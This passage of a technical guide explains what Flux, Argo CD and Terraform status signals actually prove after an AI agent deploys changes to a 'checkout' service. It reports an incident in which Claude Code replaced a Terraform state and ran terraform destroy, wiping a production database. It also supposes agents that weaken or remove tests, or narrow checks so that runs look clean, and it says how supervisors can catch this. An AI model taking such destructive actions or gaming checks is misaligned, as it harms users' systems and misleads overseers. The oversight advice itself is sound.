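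For common built-in kinds such as Deployments, kstatus has specific rules that resemble Argo CD's. For a custom resource, it goes roughly through these tests:

1. If the observed generation differs from the current generation, the object is InProgress.
2. If the Reconciling condition is True, the object is InProgress. If the Stalled condition is True, it is Failed.
3. If there is a Ready condition, True means Current and False means InProgress.
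4. If the object has none of these conditions, it is Current.

The Reconciling and Stalled conditions are present only when something is unusual, so kstatus treats their absence as a sign that nothing is wrong. But they would also be absent if the object's controller had stopped. If the object is edited after that, the problem can be detected because the observed generation lags behind the object's current generation.

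The last test has a worse gap, because it can pass an object that its controller has not yet processed. The library's documentation, *kstatus*, warns that a new object has no conditions until that processing happens, so kstatus can report it as finished. kstatus can also report an object as finished too early if the controller adds the Ready condition only once it is True. People who define a custom resource can prevent this by setting the default observed generation to -1, which never equals a real generation, as Flux does for its own kinds.

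When Ready is False, kstatus can't distinguish slow progress from a permanent failure. If cert-manager rejects a request for checkout's certificate and sets Ready to False, Flux waits until the timeout, while the Lua script for Argo CD shown earlier returns Degraded immediately.

Under its basic rules, kstatus computes each object's status from that object's own fields, so `wait: true` misses some of the same faults as Argo CD's health status. Examples include a pool size in a ConfigMap that checkout isn't using yet and a Service whose selector matches no Pods.

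### Health expressions in CEL

For custom resources that don't follow these conventions, somebody can write a health check in Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions. Flux (2025) introduced such checks in version 2.5. The following example covers the message queue from the section on Argo CD's health rules:

```yaml
wait: true
timeout: 3m
healthCheckExprs:
  - apiVersion: example.com/v1
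    kind: MessageQueue
    failed: status.error != ''
    current: status.conditions.exists(c, c.type == 'Ready' && c.status == 'True')
```

Flux evaluates an optional `inProgress` expression first, then `failed`, then `current`. The first one that returns true determines the result.

This example contains a mistake. Suppose the queue's controller writes `status.error` only when something has gone wrong. On a working queue the field doesn't exist, so the `failed` expression produces an error instead of false, and Flux never gets a usable answer from the check. It waits three minutes and sets Ready to False, although the queue works. The documentation calls references to missing fields a common error. Here the remedy is to test for the field first:

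```yaml
failed: has(status.error) && status.error != ''
```

This still fails if the object has no `status` at all, but that normally lasts only until the controller first writes one.

The documentation's own examples can also make Flux report a failure that hasn't happened. They select the conditions of one type and require `all` of them to have a given value, but in CEL `all` is true for an empty list. If an object has some conditions but none of that type, a `failed` expression of this form returns true. The `exists` function in the example above avoids this because it returns false for an empty list.

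Flux's *CEL cheatsheet* collects expressions for popular custom resources, and Flux asks contributors for evidence that their expressions work. Since version 2.9, an entry can leave out the kind and apply to a whole group of resources, according to Flux (2026). However, kinds in one group may not share the same fields.

### Attempted and applied revisions

A Kustomization's status has two revision fields. `lastAttemptedRevision` is the last revision Flux tried to apply, and `lastAppliedRevision` is the last one it applied successfully. Flux's source code updates `lastAppliedRevision` only after any health checks have passed.

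In the example with `wait: true`, the attempted revision at 14:04 is the agent's commit and the applied revision is the commit before it. The older revision doesn't describe the cluster, though, because Flux has already written the tag 1.8.33 into the Deployment's spec. A Kustomization has no automatic rollback, so everything that Flux applied before the failure stays. Somebody has to revert the commit to restore the old spec.

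Flux validates manifests before applying them, which catches many errors before any of the application's objects change. If Flux loses its connection or a permission while applying the manifests, it can leave some objects updated and others not. The `inventory` field lists objects that Flux has applied, but only by name and kind, so an entry for checkout's Deployment doesn't show which version of the spec is live.

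The two revisions can also match after a failure. In an example from the documentation, the Kustomization's path points to a folder that doesn't exist. Both revision fields contain the same commit, because the mistake is in the Kustomization object and no new commit has arrived. Ready is False, with the message "kustomization path not found".

In this example, the Ready condition has an observed generation of 3, while the Kustomization's own observed generation is still 2. Flux raises the Kustomization's number only when a generation has led to Ready or to an error that needs human intervention. For a Deployment, the same field shows only that the controller has seen the edit.

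A commit to checkout's manifests doesn't change the Kustomization object, so its generation stays the same. This makes a command from Flux's documentation risky for an agent:

```text
kubectl wait kustomization/checkout --for=condition=ready --timeout=1m
```

If the agent runs this immediately after pushing, the command succeeds at once because Ready is still True for the previous commit and the generations match. Flux's command-line tool also compares generations when it creates a source, but that check works because creating or editing the source changes its generation.

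To avoid reading the old result, the agent can ask Flux to reconcile the GitRepository and then the Kustomization. The agent makes each request by setting an annotation to a value it chooses, and Flux copies that value into `lastHandledReconcileAt` once it has acted on the request. The agent then needs to check that the applied revision, which may be a colleague's later commit, contains its edit.

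The order in which the agent reads the conditions also matters. GitLab's *Check Flux source code for status* sets out the order for a dashboard: a False Ready condition counts as failed, Stalled and Reconciling come next, and a True Ready condition counts as success only if none of those three is present.

`status.history` records earlier attempts in up to five entries, each with a revision, a result and a digest of the manifests. Repeated attempts with the same manifests and result share an entry. One documented entry records 120 reconciliations of version 1.0.0 with the result HealthCheckFailed, so a supervisor can still see that version's repeated failures after its successor became Ready.

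### Ready when Flux has skipped the change

Setting `suspend: true` on a Kustomization stops Flux from applying new commits or correcting drift. The last Ready condition remains, so a Kustomization suspended in March can still be Ready in June. A reconciliation that has already started continues, so an agent can't rely on suspension to stop a faulty rollout. If somebody suspends the GitRepository instead, Flux keeps reconciling the Kustomization, but with the files it fetched before the suspension.

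Flux can also skip a single object while the Kustomization that includes it is Ready at the agent's commit. It skips checkout's Deployment if the live object has the annotation `kustomize.toolkit.fluxcd.io/reconcile: disabled` or if the manifest has `kustomize.toolkit.fluxcd.io/ssa: Ignore`. If the manifest sets the `ssa` annotation to `IfNotPresent`, Flux applies the manifest only if the object doesn't exist yet.

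Since version 2.9, a Flux Kustomization can ignore individual fields. If an ignore rule covers the replica count and the agent changes that count from 6 to 10, Flux leaves the live count unchanged and still records the new revision as applied. Argo CD needs two settings for the same result (see the section on Synced).

The manifests can also differ from the files in Git. Flux can replace variables such as `${pool_size}` when it builds the manifests, and it substitutes an empty string if a variable is undefined and has no default. If the agent misspells the variable in checkout's ConfigMap, Flux can apply an empty pool size and report Ready. In all these cases, reading the live object reveals the problem.

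### Dependencies that were ready earlier

A Kustomization can name others in `dependsOn`, and Flux applies it only when they are Ready. This orders Kustomizations much as waves order objects in an Argo CD sync. If a dependency has no health checks, its Ready condition shows only that Flux applied its manifests, so its workloads may not be running when Flux applies the Kustomization that depends on it.

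The dependency's Ready condition may also come from an earlier release. Suppose the shop keeps checkout's database migrations in a separate repository, with a Kustomization called checkout-db. The agent pushes the column rename there and version 1.9.0 to checkout's repository. If Flux fetches checkout's commit first, checkout-db is still Ready from last week's release, and Flux starts version 1.9.0 before the column has its new name. When both Kustomizations use the same source, Flux's code prevents this by also requiring the dependency to have applied the current revision.

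Since Flux 2.7, a CEL expression can define when a dependency counts as ready. Flux's documentation has one for upgrading two components together, and this version makes the same three comparisons:

```yaml
dependsOn:
  - name: checkout-db
    readyExpr: >
      self.metadata.labels['app/version'] == dep.metadata.labels['app/version'] &&
      dep.status.conditions.exists(c, c.type == 'Ready' && c.status == 'True') &&
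      dep.status.observedGeneration == dep.metadata.generation
```

Here `dep` is the dependency and `self` is the waiting Kustomization. The expression requires that both have the same version label, that the dependency is Ready, and that its Ready status applies to its current spec. By default, the expression replaces Flux's built-in readiness check, so all three checks are needed. An expression that compared only labels would accept a dependency whose Ready condition was False.

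Even the full expression can pass too early, because Kubernetes doesn't raise an object's generation when only a label changes. If the agent changes only checkout-db's label to 1.9.0, the labels match, the generations match, and Ready is still True from last week. Changing the spec in the same edit, for instance an image tag in the Kustomization's `images` field, avoids this problem.

### HelmRelease

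Argo CD uses Helm only to render manifests, while Flux can have Helm install and upgrade a chart through an object called a HelmRelease. A HelmRelease's Ready condition covers more by default because, according to Flux's *Helm Releases*, Flux waits for the chart's objects to become ready and its Jobs to complete, with a default timeout of 5 minutes. The `disableWait` option turns off this waiting.

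Flux often applies a HelmRelease from Git through a Kustomization. Without health checks, that Kustomization is Ready as soon as Flux has stored the edited HelmRelease in the cluster, which may be before the upgrade begins. The agent therefore has to read the HelmRelease's Ready condition, or add a health check that makes the Kustomization wait until the HelmRelease is Ready.

Flux 2.8 switched HelmReleases to kstatus by default, including existing ones, so upgrading Flux can change the result for an unchanged chart. Patch releases can also change it. For example, Flux 2.8.1 fixed the health check for StatefulSets whose Pods Kubernetes couldn't schedule during a rollout.

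#### Tests

A chart can include tests, which are usually Pods that call the application and exit with success or failure. Flux runs them after an install or upgrade if `test.enable` is true. If a test fails, Flux marks the release as failed, unless `ignoreFailures` is on, in which case Ready can still be True. Filters can also exclude tests by name. A supervisor should check an agent's commit for both `ignoreFailures` and filters.

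In one documented status, the Released condition is True with the reason InstallSucceeded, and Helm's own status for the release is "deployed", but Ready is False because the first of four tests failed. The other three tests have no start time, so this status gives no evidence about the features they would have tested.

#### Retries and rollback

By default, Flux does not retry a failed upgrade or roll it back, so the partly updated objects stay in the cluster. If `upgrade.remediation.retries` is set to 3, Flux tries again up to three more times and rolls back to the previous release after each failure, including the last. An agent that checks the Pods during this sequence may find either version.

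The alternative strategy, RetryOnFailure, retries a failed upgrade every five minutes by default and never rolls back. Flux recommends it for workloads that can't tolerate a rollback, such as many databases. Flux 2.8.2 added an option to make RetryOnFailure the default, after HelmReleases without a retry strategy got stuck when a new revision cancelled their health checks.

After a rollback, all six Pods of checkout can be available and serving customers, on the old version. A check of the Pods' health would pass. The conditions distinguish the cases as follows, for an upgrade from 1.8.3 to 1.9.0:

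| | Upgrade succeeded | Upgrade failed, then rollback | Test failed, then rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | True, UpgradeSucceeded or TestSucceeded | False, RollbackSucceeded | False, RollbackSucceeded |
| Released | True, UpgradeSucceeded | False, UpgradeFailed | True, UpgradeSucceeded |
| TestSuccess | True if tests are on | Absent | False, TestFailed |
| Remediated | Absent | True, RollbackSucceeded | True, RollbackSucceeded |
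| Version running | 1.9.0 | 1.8.3 | 1.8.3 |

An agent that searches the status for "Succeeded" will find it in every column. In the last column, even the Released condition suggests that the upgrade is in place.

The revision fields help less here because a HelmRelease records the chart version instead of a Git commit. If the agent changes only the image tag in the chart's values, the chart version stays the same. Each history entry also has a digest of the values, which will differ after such a change, and the image in the live Deployment shows which version Kubernetes is meant to run.

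Flux also doesn't compare a HelmRelease with the live objects unless somebody turns on drift detection. Without it, an engineer could set checkout's image back to 1.8.3 by hand and the HelmRelease would stay Ready. In `warn` mode, Flux sets a Drifted condition but leaves the edit in place, and in `enabled` mode it reverts it.

### Flux fields and their nearest equivalents in Argo CD

| Flux | Nearest in Argo CD | Main difference |
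|---|---|---|
| GitRepository's artifact revision | Sync revision | Flux has only fetched this commit. Argo CD has also compared it with the cluster. |
| Kustomization's `lastAttemptedRevision` | Operation revision | Flux reapplies manifests at every interval. Argo CD starts an operation only when a sync is due. |
| Kustomization's `lastAppliedRevision` | Revision of the latest history entry | With health checks on, the Flux field moves only after they pass. |
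| Ready True, without health checks | Operation phase Succeeded | Argo CD may have waited for health between waves. |
| Ready True, with `wait: true` | Succeeded and Healthy together | Flux's result dates from its last reconciliation. Argo CD updates health when objects change. |
| Reconciling True | Operation phase Running | With `wait: true`, Flux's condition also covers the wait for the last objects to become healthy. |
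| Ready False, HealthCheckFailed | Degraded, or Progressing for too long | Flux applies its own time limit to every kind of object. |
| HelmRelease's Drifted condition | OutOfSync | Flux sets the condition only if drift detection is on. |
| HelmRelease's Remediated condition | None | Argo CD doesn't roll back automatically after a failed sync. |
| `suspend: true` | `skip-reconcile` annotation | Flux's setting is part of the object's spec, so changing it raises the generation. |
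| `dependsOn` | Sync waves | Flux orders whole Kustomizations or HelmReleases. Waves order objects within one sync. |

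## What a successful or failed Terraform apply establishes

When `terraform apply`, the command that changes infrastructure, succeeds, it prints a line such as "Apply complete! Resources: 0 added, 1 changed, 0 destroyed" and returns exit code 0, which signals success to the calling script or agent. Together, these establish that every planned operation returned without an error. For checkout's database, this may mean only that the cloud provider has accepted a request to enlarge it next Sunday.

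### From the files to the result

A resource is anything Terraform manages, such as a database or a firewall rule. For each cloud, Terraform uses a plug-in called a provider, which turns its operations into requests to that cloud's API. The Terraform state records the last known attributes of each managed object and links each resource in the configuration files to a real object.

HashiCorp is the company that develops Terraform. According to HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* and HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, a normal run goes through these steps:

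1. Terraform locks the state so that no other run can change it.
2. The provider reads every object that the state lists, and Terraform updates its record. This step is the refresh.
3. Terraform compares the files with the refreshed record and lists the objects to create, update or delete. This list is the plan.
4. Once somebody has approved the plan, Terraform calls the provider for each change.
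5. Terraform writes the new state, unlocks it and reports the result.

The `-auto-approve` option skips the approval prompt. Terraform can also apply a saved plan, performing its actions without planning again.

The order in step 4 comes from a dependency graph. A resource depends on any other resource that its definition refers to. Terraform starts on a resource as soon as it has finished everything the resource depends on, and by default it works on up to 10 resources at once, according to HashiCorp's *Dependency Graph*.

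According to HashiCorp's *Resource Lifecycle*, which covers an older version of Terraform, the provider receives each object's current state and planned change, makes the necessary requests, and returns the object's new attributes or an error. Terraform doesn't contact the cloud separately to confirm the change, so a success depends on the provider's criteria for completion.

### What the exit code proves

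Terraform doesn't print its "Apply complete" summary after a failed run, even if nine of ten changes went through. In HashiCorp's source code, the apply command returns if the operation failed, before it reaches the line that prints the summary.

A successful run may have changed nothing. If the agent edits one folder and runs Terraform in another, the result can be "Apply complete! Resources: 0 added, 0 changed, 0 destroyed" with exit code 0. A script that only searches the output for "Apply complete" would treat this run as successful, so it should also compare the three numbers with the plan.

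The agent can also read the wrong exit code. Agents often shorten long output with a command such as `terraform apply | tail -20`. By default, the shell then returns the exit code of `tail`, which is 0 even if Terraform failed. Bash's `pipefail` setting prevents this.

Exit code 1 is even less specific. HashiCorp's code for running an apply returns a failure in all of these cases:

| What happened | Did any objects change? |
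|---|---|
| Terraform couldn't lock the state or produce a plan | No |
| Somebody declined the plan | No |
| A provider call failed | Possibly, because other calls may have succeeded |
| Every call succeeded, but Terraform couldn't save the state | Yes, all of them |
| Terraform saved the state but couldn't unlock it | Yes, all of them |

An agent that treats every exit code 1 as "nothing happened" may therefore create the same objects twice.

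### A database resize that waits for Sunday

Suppose checkout's database runs on Amazon RDS, the hosted database service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). The database's instance class sets its processor and memory, and by default a class with more memory allows more connections. The agent changes the class in the Terraform file from `db.t3.small` to `db.t3.medium` to raise the connection limit from 200 to 400.

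Unless the request asks for an immediate change, AWS queues such a change until the next maintenance window, a weekly period that the customer can choose, according to AWS's *Using the schedule modifications setting*. AWS gives a change to the instance class as an example. Terraform's AWS provider doesn't ask for an immediate change by default. Its documentation, which OpenFabr's *Resource* reproduces, warns that a plan may show a difference because a change hasn't taken place yet.

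HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage AWS RDS instances*, which uses an old version of the provider, demonstrates the effect. The tutorial raises a database's storage from 5 to 10 GB. The apply succeeds with one resource changed, but the next plan proposes the same change again.

For checkout, the sequence might look like this, with invented times:

| Time | Event | Terraform's output | Class in use |
|---|---|---|---|
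| Tuesday 14:00 | The agent applies the edit | Apply complete, 1 changed | `db.t3.small` |
| Tuesday 14:05 | The agent runs a second plan | 1 to change | `db.t3.small` |
| Sunday 03:00 | The maintenance window begins, and AWS resizes the database | None | Changing |
| Sunday 04:00 | Somebody runs another plan | No changes | `db.t3.medium` |

From Tuesday to Sunday the database keeps its old connection limit, which is too low if all of checkout's Pods fill their enlarged pools.

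An agent that sees the difference on Tuesday may apply again. Terraform would report another success with one resource changed, but AWS would still wait until Sunday to make the change. Setting `apply_immediately` to true in the Terraform file makes AWS act at once, and the run takes longer because Terraform waits for the database to restart. HashiCorp warns of unexpected downtime, and the restart could interrupt payments. AWS would also carry out every other change in the queue, including any that a colleague had deliberately left for Sunday. The agent should ask before it uses this setting in production.

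### Ten resources, of which the fourth fails

Suppose the agent's next task is to move the shop's sales reports to a read replica, which is a read-only copy of the database. The Terraform files describe ten new resources. Terraform fails to create the fourth, the replica, because the shop's AWS account has reached its limit on databases.

| No. | Resource | Depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
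| 1 | Encryption key | None | Created |
| 2 | Storage for finished reports | 1 | Created |
| 3 | Firewall group | None | Created |
| 4 | Read replica | 1, 3 | Failed |
| 5 | Network name for the replica | 4 | Not started |
| 6 | Alarm for the replica's load | 4 | Not started |
| 7 | Message queue for report requests | None | Created |
| 8 | Access role for the report program | None | Created |
| 9 | Permission for the role to read the queue | 7, 8 | Created |
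| 10 | Dashboard that displays the alarm | 6 | Not started |

The numbers only label the resources. Terraform can start on 1, 3, 7 and 8 together, and an error in the replica doesn't stop work on resources that don't depend on it. The code excerpt in *graph evaluation*, a third-party guide to Terraform's internals, shows that Terraform works on a resource only if its dependencies succeeded, and otherwise records "upstream failed". Terraform leaves these follow-on errors out of its output, so the agent would see one error, for the replica, while four resources are missing.

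After the failed run, the state contains the six objects that exist. HashiCorp's source code shows that Terraform writes the state before it checks whether the apply had errors, so a failed provider call doesn't stop it from saving the results of the other calls. When the check finds an error, Terraform exits with code 1.

Terraform doesn't remove the six objects. HashiCorp says Terraform doesn't automatically roll back a partly completed apply, and warns that the infrastructure may be left in an invalid state. A rollback would need further provider calls, which could also fail, and no call can restore data that an earlier step deleted. Reverting the agent's commit in Git changes only the files, and the next plan would propose to delete the six objects.

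If the files stay as they are, the next plan will be "4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy", for the replica and the three resources that depend on it. Applying it will keep failing until AWS raises the limit.

Classmethod's *Recovered from remote state after Terraform apply failed midway* (2026) describes an engineer applying a plan to create five resources. AWS refused to let Terraform tag two storage objects, and Terraform exited with code 1 after creating the other three. The state's serial number, which rises each time Terraform saves a changed state, had gone from 0 to 1. The engineer compared the state with what AWS reported, and both had the same three objects.

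After adding the missing permission, the engineer discarded the old plan and made a new one. It had two objects to add, as expected, but also two to change, a tag containing the source commit and a validation record. Even a simple recovery plan can contain more than the missing resources, so somebody should read it before approving it.

An agent can find every change that didn't complete by running the apply with the `-json` option. HashiCorp's *Machine-readable UI Output Reference* lists the messages this produces, including `planned_change` for each planned resource, then `apply_complete` or `apply_errored` for each one Terraform worked on. In the example, there would be ten planned changes, six completions and one error. Terraform never started on the three resources that have neither result.

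### Tainted objects

The replica's failure was simple because AWS refused the request and created nothing. If AWS had instead accepted the request and the build had failed halfway, an object would exist but might not work.

Terraform marks such an object as tainted in its state. According to HashiCorp's *Forcing Re-creation of Resources*, this happens when a complex object is only partly created, or when creation succeeds but a provisioner, a script that Terraform runs afterwards, fails. In the next plan, Terraform proposes to delete the object and create a new one. The plan in the example would show "4 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy", because Terraform counts a replacement as one addition and one deletion.

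If a provisioner fails while Terraform is creating a resource, Terraform marks the resource as tainted and plans to replace it. Replacing a half-built replica loses nothing, but replacing a new main database that people have since started using would delete their data. If the resource works despite the failure, `terraform untaint` removes the mark.

The absence of a taint isn't evidence that an object works. HashiCorp gives the example of a virtual machine that is still running after the software inside it has crashed. Terraform manages only the machine as a whole, so it typically won't detect the crash, and the next plan will leave the machine unchanged. To have Terraform rebuild it, somebody has to name it with the `-replace` option.

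### A replacement that the next plan leaves out

The next plan usually contains whatever a failed run didn't finish, but not always. The exception in *Replace_triggered_by behavior after terraform failure*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, involves a setting that replaces one resource whenever another changes. A user had set resource B to be replaced whenever resource A changed:

1. The plan contained an update of A and a replacement of B.
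2. Terraform updated A.
3. The replacement of B failed because the cloud was limiting the rate of requests.
4. The next plan contained no change to B.

The setting triggers B's replacement only when Terraform plans a change to A. By step 4, A already matched the files, so nothing triggered the replacement. B remained in its old form, and Terraform had no record that it still needed replacing.

One reply called this an accepted drawback of the original design and recommended `-replace` for B. The same person thought Terraform could mark such resources as tainted and wasn't sure why it hadn't done so here. Another person suggested adding a dummy resource to trigger the replacement when somebody edits a variable.

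After a failed run, a plan with no changes doesn't prove that the work is complete. The agent also has to check what happened to each action in the failed run's plan. The JSON messages would show that the replacement of B was planned but never completed.

### Objects that exist but aren't in the state

Terraform can also lose its record of an object it created. The next plan then includes creating the object again. Applying that plan may fail, if the cloud doesn't allow two objects with the same name, or it may create a second copy that the shop pays for.

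An apply can fail because Terraform can't save the state, for instance when it can't reach the remote storage that holds it. According to HashiCorp's source code, Terraform then writes the state to a file called `errored.tfstate` in the folder where it is running. The error message includes the command for uploading the file, `terraform state push errored.tfstate`, and a warning that running `terraform apply` again before the upload would create a forked state, which is harder to recover. An agent that retries every failed command would run `terraform apply` again without uploading the file.

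Many pipelines run Terraform in a temporary container, and the file disappears with the container unless the pipeline saves it. HashiCorp's hosted service uploads the file automatically if its agent program is recent enough, according to HashiCorp's *Recover Terraform State From Failed Apply Run*. If Terraform can't write the file either, it prints the state to the terminal. If that fails too, somebody has to import each object into the state by hand.

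According to its source code, Terraform writes an errored state file only when it can't save the state, so an ordinary provider error doesn't produce one. HashiCorp's *How to download and analyze errored state files in Terraform Enterprise* suggests, however, that every failed apply leaves this file.

An apply that ends abruptly can also leave Terraform's state record incomplete. freeCodeCamp's *How Enterprise Teams Manage Infrastructure at Scale with Terraform* gives the example of a job killed halfway through an apply when the pipeline reaches its 60-minute limit. Terraform saves the state at intervals during a run, so the record may lack only the latest changes. The state may also remain locked, in which case later runs fail until somebody removes the lock.

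*Terraform resources not tracked after failure, even when successfully deployed*, another forum thread, describes a large network deployment on Microsoft Azure that failed when it was about 90 per cent complete. Terraform had printed "creation complete" for the finished objects, and they were visible in Azure, but they weren't in Terraform's state. The user had occasionally seen this on smaller deployments too, and nobody in the thread found the cause. A "creation complete" message is good evidence that an object exists, but weaker evidence that Terraform will continue to manage it.

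### Options and settings that weaken a clean result

"Apply complete" and "No changes" both refer to the resources and attributes that Terraform compared. Several options and settings narrow the comparison:

- `-target` limits a run to the named resources and whatever they depend on. The agent could resize the database and leave its other edits unapplied. HashiCorp advises against routine use because it can lead to undetected drift.
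- `-refresh=false` skips the refresh, so Terraform compares the files with its old record. If an engineer shrank the database by hand on Monday, such a plan on Tuesday could show no changes.
- `ignore_changes`, a setting in a resource's definition, makes Terraform ignore later differences in the attributes it names. If it covers the instance class, the agent's edit to `db.t3.medium` produces no change at all, and the apply succeeds.
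- `terraform state rm` removes an object from the state without deleting it. If the agent also removes the resource from the files, later plans are clean while the object keeps running.

A supervisor can find `ignore_changes` in the Terraform files. The other three don't appear there, so to detect them the supervisor needs a log of the commands the agent ran.

### An agent with a missing state, then the wrong one

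If the state is missing, Terraform plans as though nothing existed. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (Alexey Grigorev, 2026) describes how this led to the loss of a production system. Grigorev was moving a website to AWS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. To save a few dollars a month, and against the agent's advice, Grigorev added the site to the Terraform setup that already managed DataTalks.Club's course platform. The state for that setup was on an old computer.

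1. The agent ran a plan and an apply without the state. Grigorev noticed a long list of resources to create, although the infrastructure already existed, and cancelled the run. Terraform had already created some duplicates.
2. The agent began to delete the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder, including the state, to the new computer.
3. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state with the old one, which described the production platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
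4. The agent switched to `terraform destroy`, on the grounds that Terraform should remove what Terraform had created. The command completed.

It had deleted the platform's network, load balancers and database, including the database's automated backups. AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and used it to restore the database about 24 hours later. One of the tables had 1,943,200 rows.

In step 4, Terraform accurately reported destroying the objects in its state, but the agent and Grigorev were mistaken about which objects those were. If the first apply had finished without a name conflict, it would have printed "Apply complete" and a second plan would have shown no changes, but both results would have described a duplicate of the production system.

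No check after the apply can make up for using the wrong state, so the agent should check the state before planning. `terraform state list` prints the resources in the state, and if checkout's database isn't there, the agent should stop. A plan to create things that already exist is also a warning that the state is wrong. Grigorev accepts the blame for relying too much on the agent, and has since moved the state to shared storage and now reviews every plan and runs the commands personally.

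### A second plan

With the right state, the simplest further check is to run a full plan straight after the apply. The refresh makes the provider read the live objects again, which is how the delayed resize became visible in HashiCorp's tutorial. An agent should add the option `-detailed-exitcode`, because without it a plan returns 0 whether or not it contains changes. The option gives three results:

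| Exit code | Meaning | After an apply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The plan succeeded and contains no changes | The compared attributes match the files |
| 1 | The plan failed | Nothing established |
| 2 | The plan succeeded and contains changes | Somebody has to read the plan |

Exit code 2 can occur even when the agent's change worked. A colleague may have edited something in the meantime, or the cloud may store a value in a slightly different form from the files, so the difference never goes away. Exit code 0 doesn't rule out a lost replacement, and it doesn't cover objects that are in neither the files nor the state.

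### Postconditions and check blocks

People can also write tests into the Terraform files. A postcondition belongs to one resource, and Terraform evaluates it after changing that resource. If it is false, the run fails and Terraform skips anything that depends on the resource. A check block isn't tied to a resource and can look up live data, but if its condition is false, Terraform only prints a warning and the run still succeeds.

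The following example tests the database's class in both ways:

```hcl
resource "aws_db_instance" "checkout" {
  identifier     = "checkout"
  instance_class = "db.t3.medium"
  # other settings

  lifecycle {
    postcondition {
      condition     = self.instance_class == "db.t3.medium"
      error_message = "The database still has its old class."
    }
  }
}

check "database_class" {
  data "aws_db_instance" "live" {
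    db_instance_identifier = aws_db_instance.checkout.identifier
  }
  assert {
    condition     = data.aws_db_instance.live.db_instance_class == "db.t3.medium"
    error_message = "AWS hasn't resized the database yet."
  }
}
```

The postcondition tests the attributes the provider returned after the change. If they still contain `db.t3.small`, Terraform exits with code 1, but the resize stays in AWS's queue. The check block reads the class from AWS again, and on Tuesday it would print a warning and the run would exit with code 0.

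An agent that reads only the last line of output sees "Apply complete!" and misses that warning, because HashiCorp's source code has Terraform print warnings just before the summary. A team that wants a false condition to stop the agent should use a postcondition or have its pipeline search the output for warnings. A supervisor should also look for commits that weaken or remove either kind of test.

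### Asking the cloud provider directly

`terraform show` looks like a way to inspect the live system, but it prints the stored state without a refresh. In HashiCorp's tutorial on applying changes, the reader deletes a storage bucket by hand, and `terraform show` still lists it. A direct query to the cloud doesn't depend on Terraform's record. For checkout's database, it could be:

```text
aws rds describe-db-instances --db-instance-identifier checkout \
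  --query 'DBInstances[0].[DBInstanceClass,DBInstanceStatus,PendingModifiedValues]'
```

On Tuesday, the answer would include the class `db.t3.small`, the status `available`, and `db.t3.medium` among the pending values. This is more informative than the second plan because it shows that AWS has accepted the change but not yet applied it. Without the pending value, the agent couldn't tell whether the change had been delayed or lost.

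Even this query cannot confirm some changes. Suppose the agent had kept the small database and raised the connection limit through a parameter group, a separate AWS object that holds database settings. Some of these settings take effect only when the database restarts. Instacart's *Terraforming RDS* explains that AWS stores the new value in the group and applies it later. A second plan could then show no changes because the group would match the Terraform file, and the database's class would be correct because nobody had changed it. The agent would have to query the database itself. In PostgreSQL, `SHOW max_connections` returns the limit in force, which would be 200 until the restart and 400 after it.

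## Why an application can be Synced and Healthy but broken

From Tuesday afternoon until Sunday morning, checkout's database allows up to 200 connections, while checkout's six Pods can try to open 300. All three of the agent's edits have been accepted. The new image started a rollout, the new Pods read the pool size of 50 at startup, and AWS has scheduled the move to a larger database for Sunday. Argo CD reports the Application as Synced and Healthy, and both statuses are accurate.

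### Checkout on Friday evening

Suppose each pool opens a connection only when a request needs one. The table shows three levels of load, assuming every Pod gets an equal share of the requests and no other program uses the database.

| Load | Connections needed | Before the change: pools of 10, limit 200 | Until Sunday: pools of 50, limit 200 | After the resize: pools of 50, limit 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
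| Quiet afternoon | 48 | 48 open | 48 open | 48 open |
| Busy lunchtime | 120 | 60 open, 60 requests wait | 120 open | 120 open |
| Friday evening | 270 | 60 open, 210 requests wait | 200 open, the database refuses 70 | 270 open |

Before the change, checkout could open at most 60 connections, so it could never exhaust the database. When no connection was free, requests had to wait, and some timed out, which is what the shop complained about. The larger pools solve this at lunchtime, so if the agent measured timeouts on Wednesday at noon, it would find that they had stopped.

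On Friday evening each Pod needs 45 connections, but the database can provide only about 33 per Pod, so requests that can't get a connection fail. Any other program that needs a new connection to this database also fails, which could not have happened with checkout's old pools.

The readiness probe checks only that the checkout process responds, which doesn't require a database connection. All six Pods therefore stay ready and the Application stays Healthy while customers see errors. Checking checkout's error rate would reveal the fault, as would comparing the database's open connections with its limit.

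Sunday's resize ends the errors but leaves few spare connections. During a rollout the shop's settings allow 8 Pods, which could open 400 connections, exactly the new limit. If an autoscaler raised checkout to 14 Pods, they could try to open 700, compared with 140 with the old pools.

Many other faults, including those below, can leave Argo CD reporting Healthy and Synced at the agent's commit, and a Flux Kustomization Ready even with `wait: true`.

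### A setting that running Pods haven't read

Suppose the agent responds to Friday's errors by lowering the pool size in the ConfigMap from 50 to 25, so that even eight Pods would stay within the limit of 200. Argo CD applies the commit and reports Synced and Healthy within seconds, but the errors continue. Editing a ConfigMap doesn't trigger a rollout, so the six Pods still have pools of 50.

Whether waiting helps depends on how the Pods receive the setting:

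- **Environment variable:** A running container keeps the old value. In a tutorial by Kubernetes, a container prints that a basket is full of apples, and goes on printing this after somebody changes the ConfigMap to mangoes. Only new Pods print the new value.
- **Mounted file:** The kubelet updates the file after a delay, but the application has to read it again.
- **File mounted with the `subPath` option:** The file in the running container never changes, according to Kubernetes.

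If an autoscaler adds Pods in the meantime, they start with pools of 25, so checkout runs with a mix of old and new settings.

A Pod that started before the edit can't have read the new value at startup, so comparing the Pod's start time with the time of the edit shows the fault. Reading the mounted file inside the container is weaker evidence, because the file can contain 25 while the process still uses the 50 it loaded on Tuesday. A log entry in which checkout records its pool size is better evidence.

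The command `kubectl rollout restart deployment checkout` replaces the Pods. Some teams automate this by putting a checksum of the settings into the Pod template, so that a new setting changes the template. Teams can also use Stakater's Reloader, a controller that patches the Deployment when it detects a change to the ConfigMap. A third method is to create a ConfigMap with a new name for every change. Updating the Deployment to refer to the new name starts a rollout, and Argo CD's health status then depends on Pods that have the new setting.

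### A Service without Pods

Suppose checkout's Service selects `app: chekout`, but the Pods have the label `app: checkout`. The Service has no Pods to send requests to. It is still Synced because the misspelling is the same in Git and in the cluster. It is also Healthy because Argo CD always counts a Service of this type as Healthy. The readiness probe passes because the kubelet sends it to the Pod's IP address, not through the Service.

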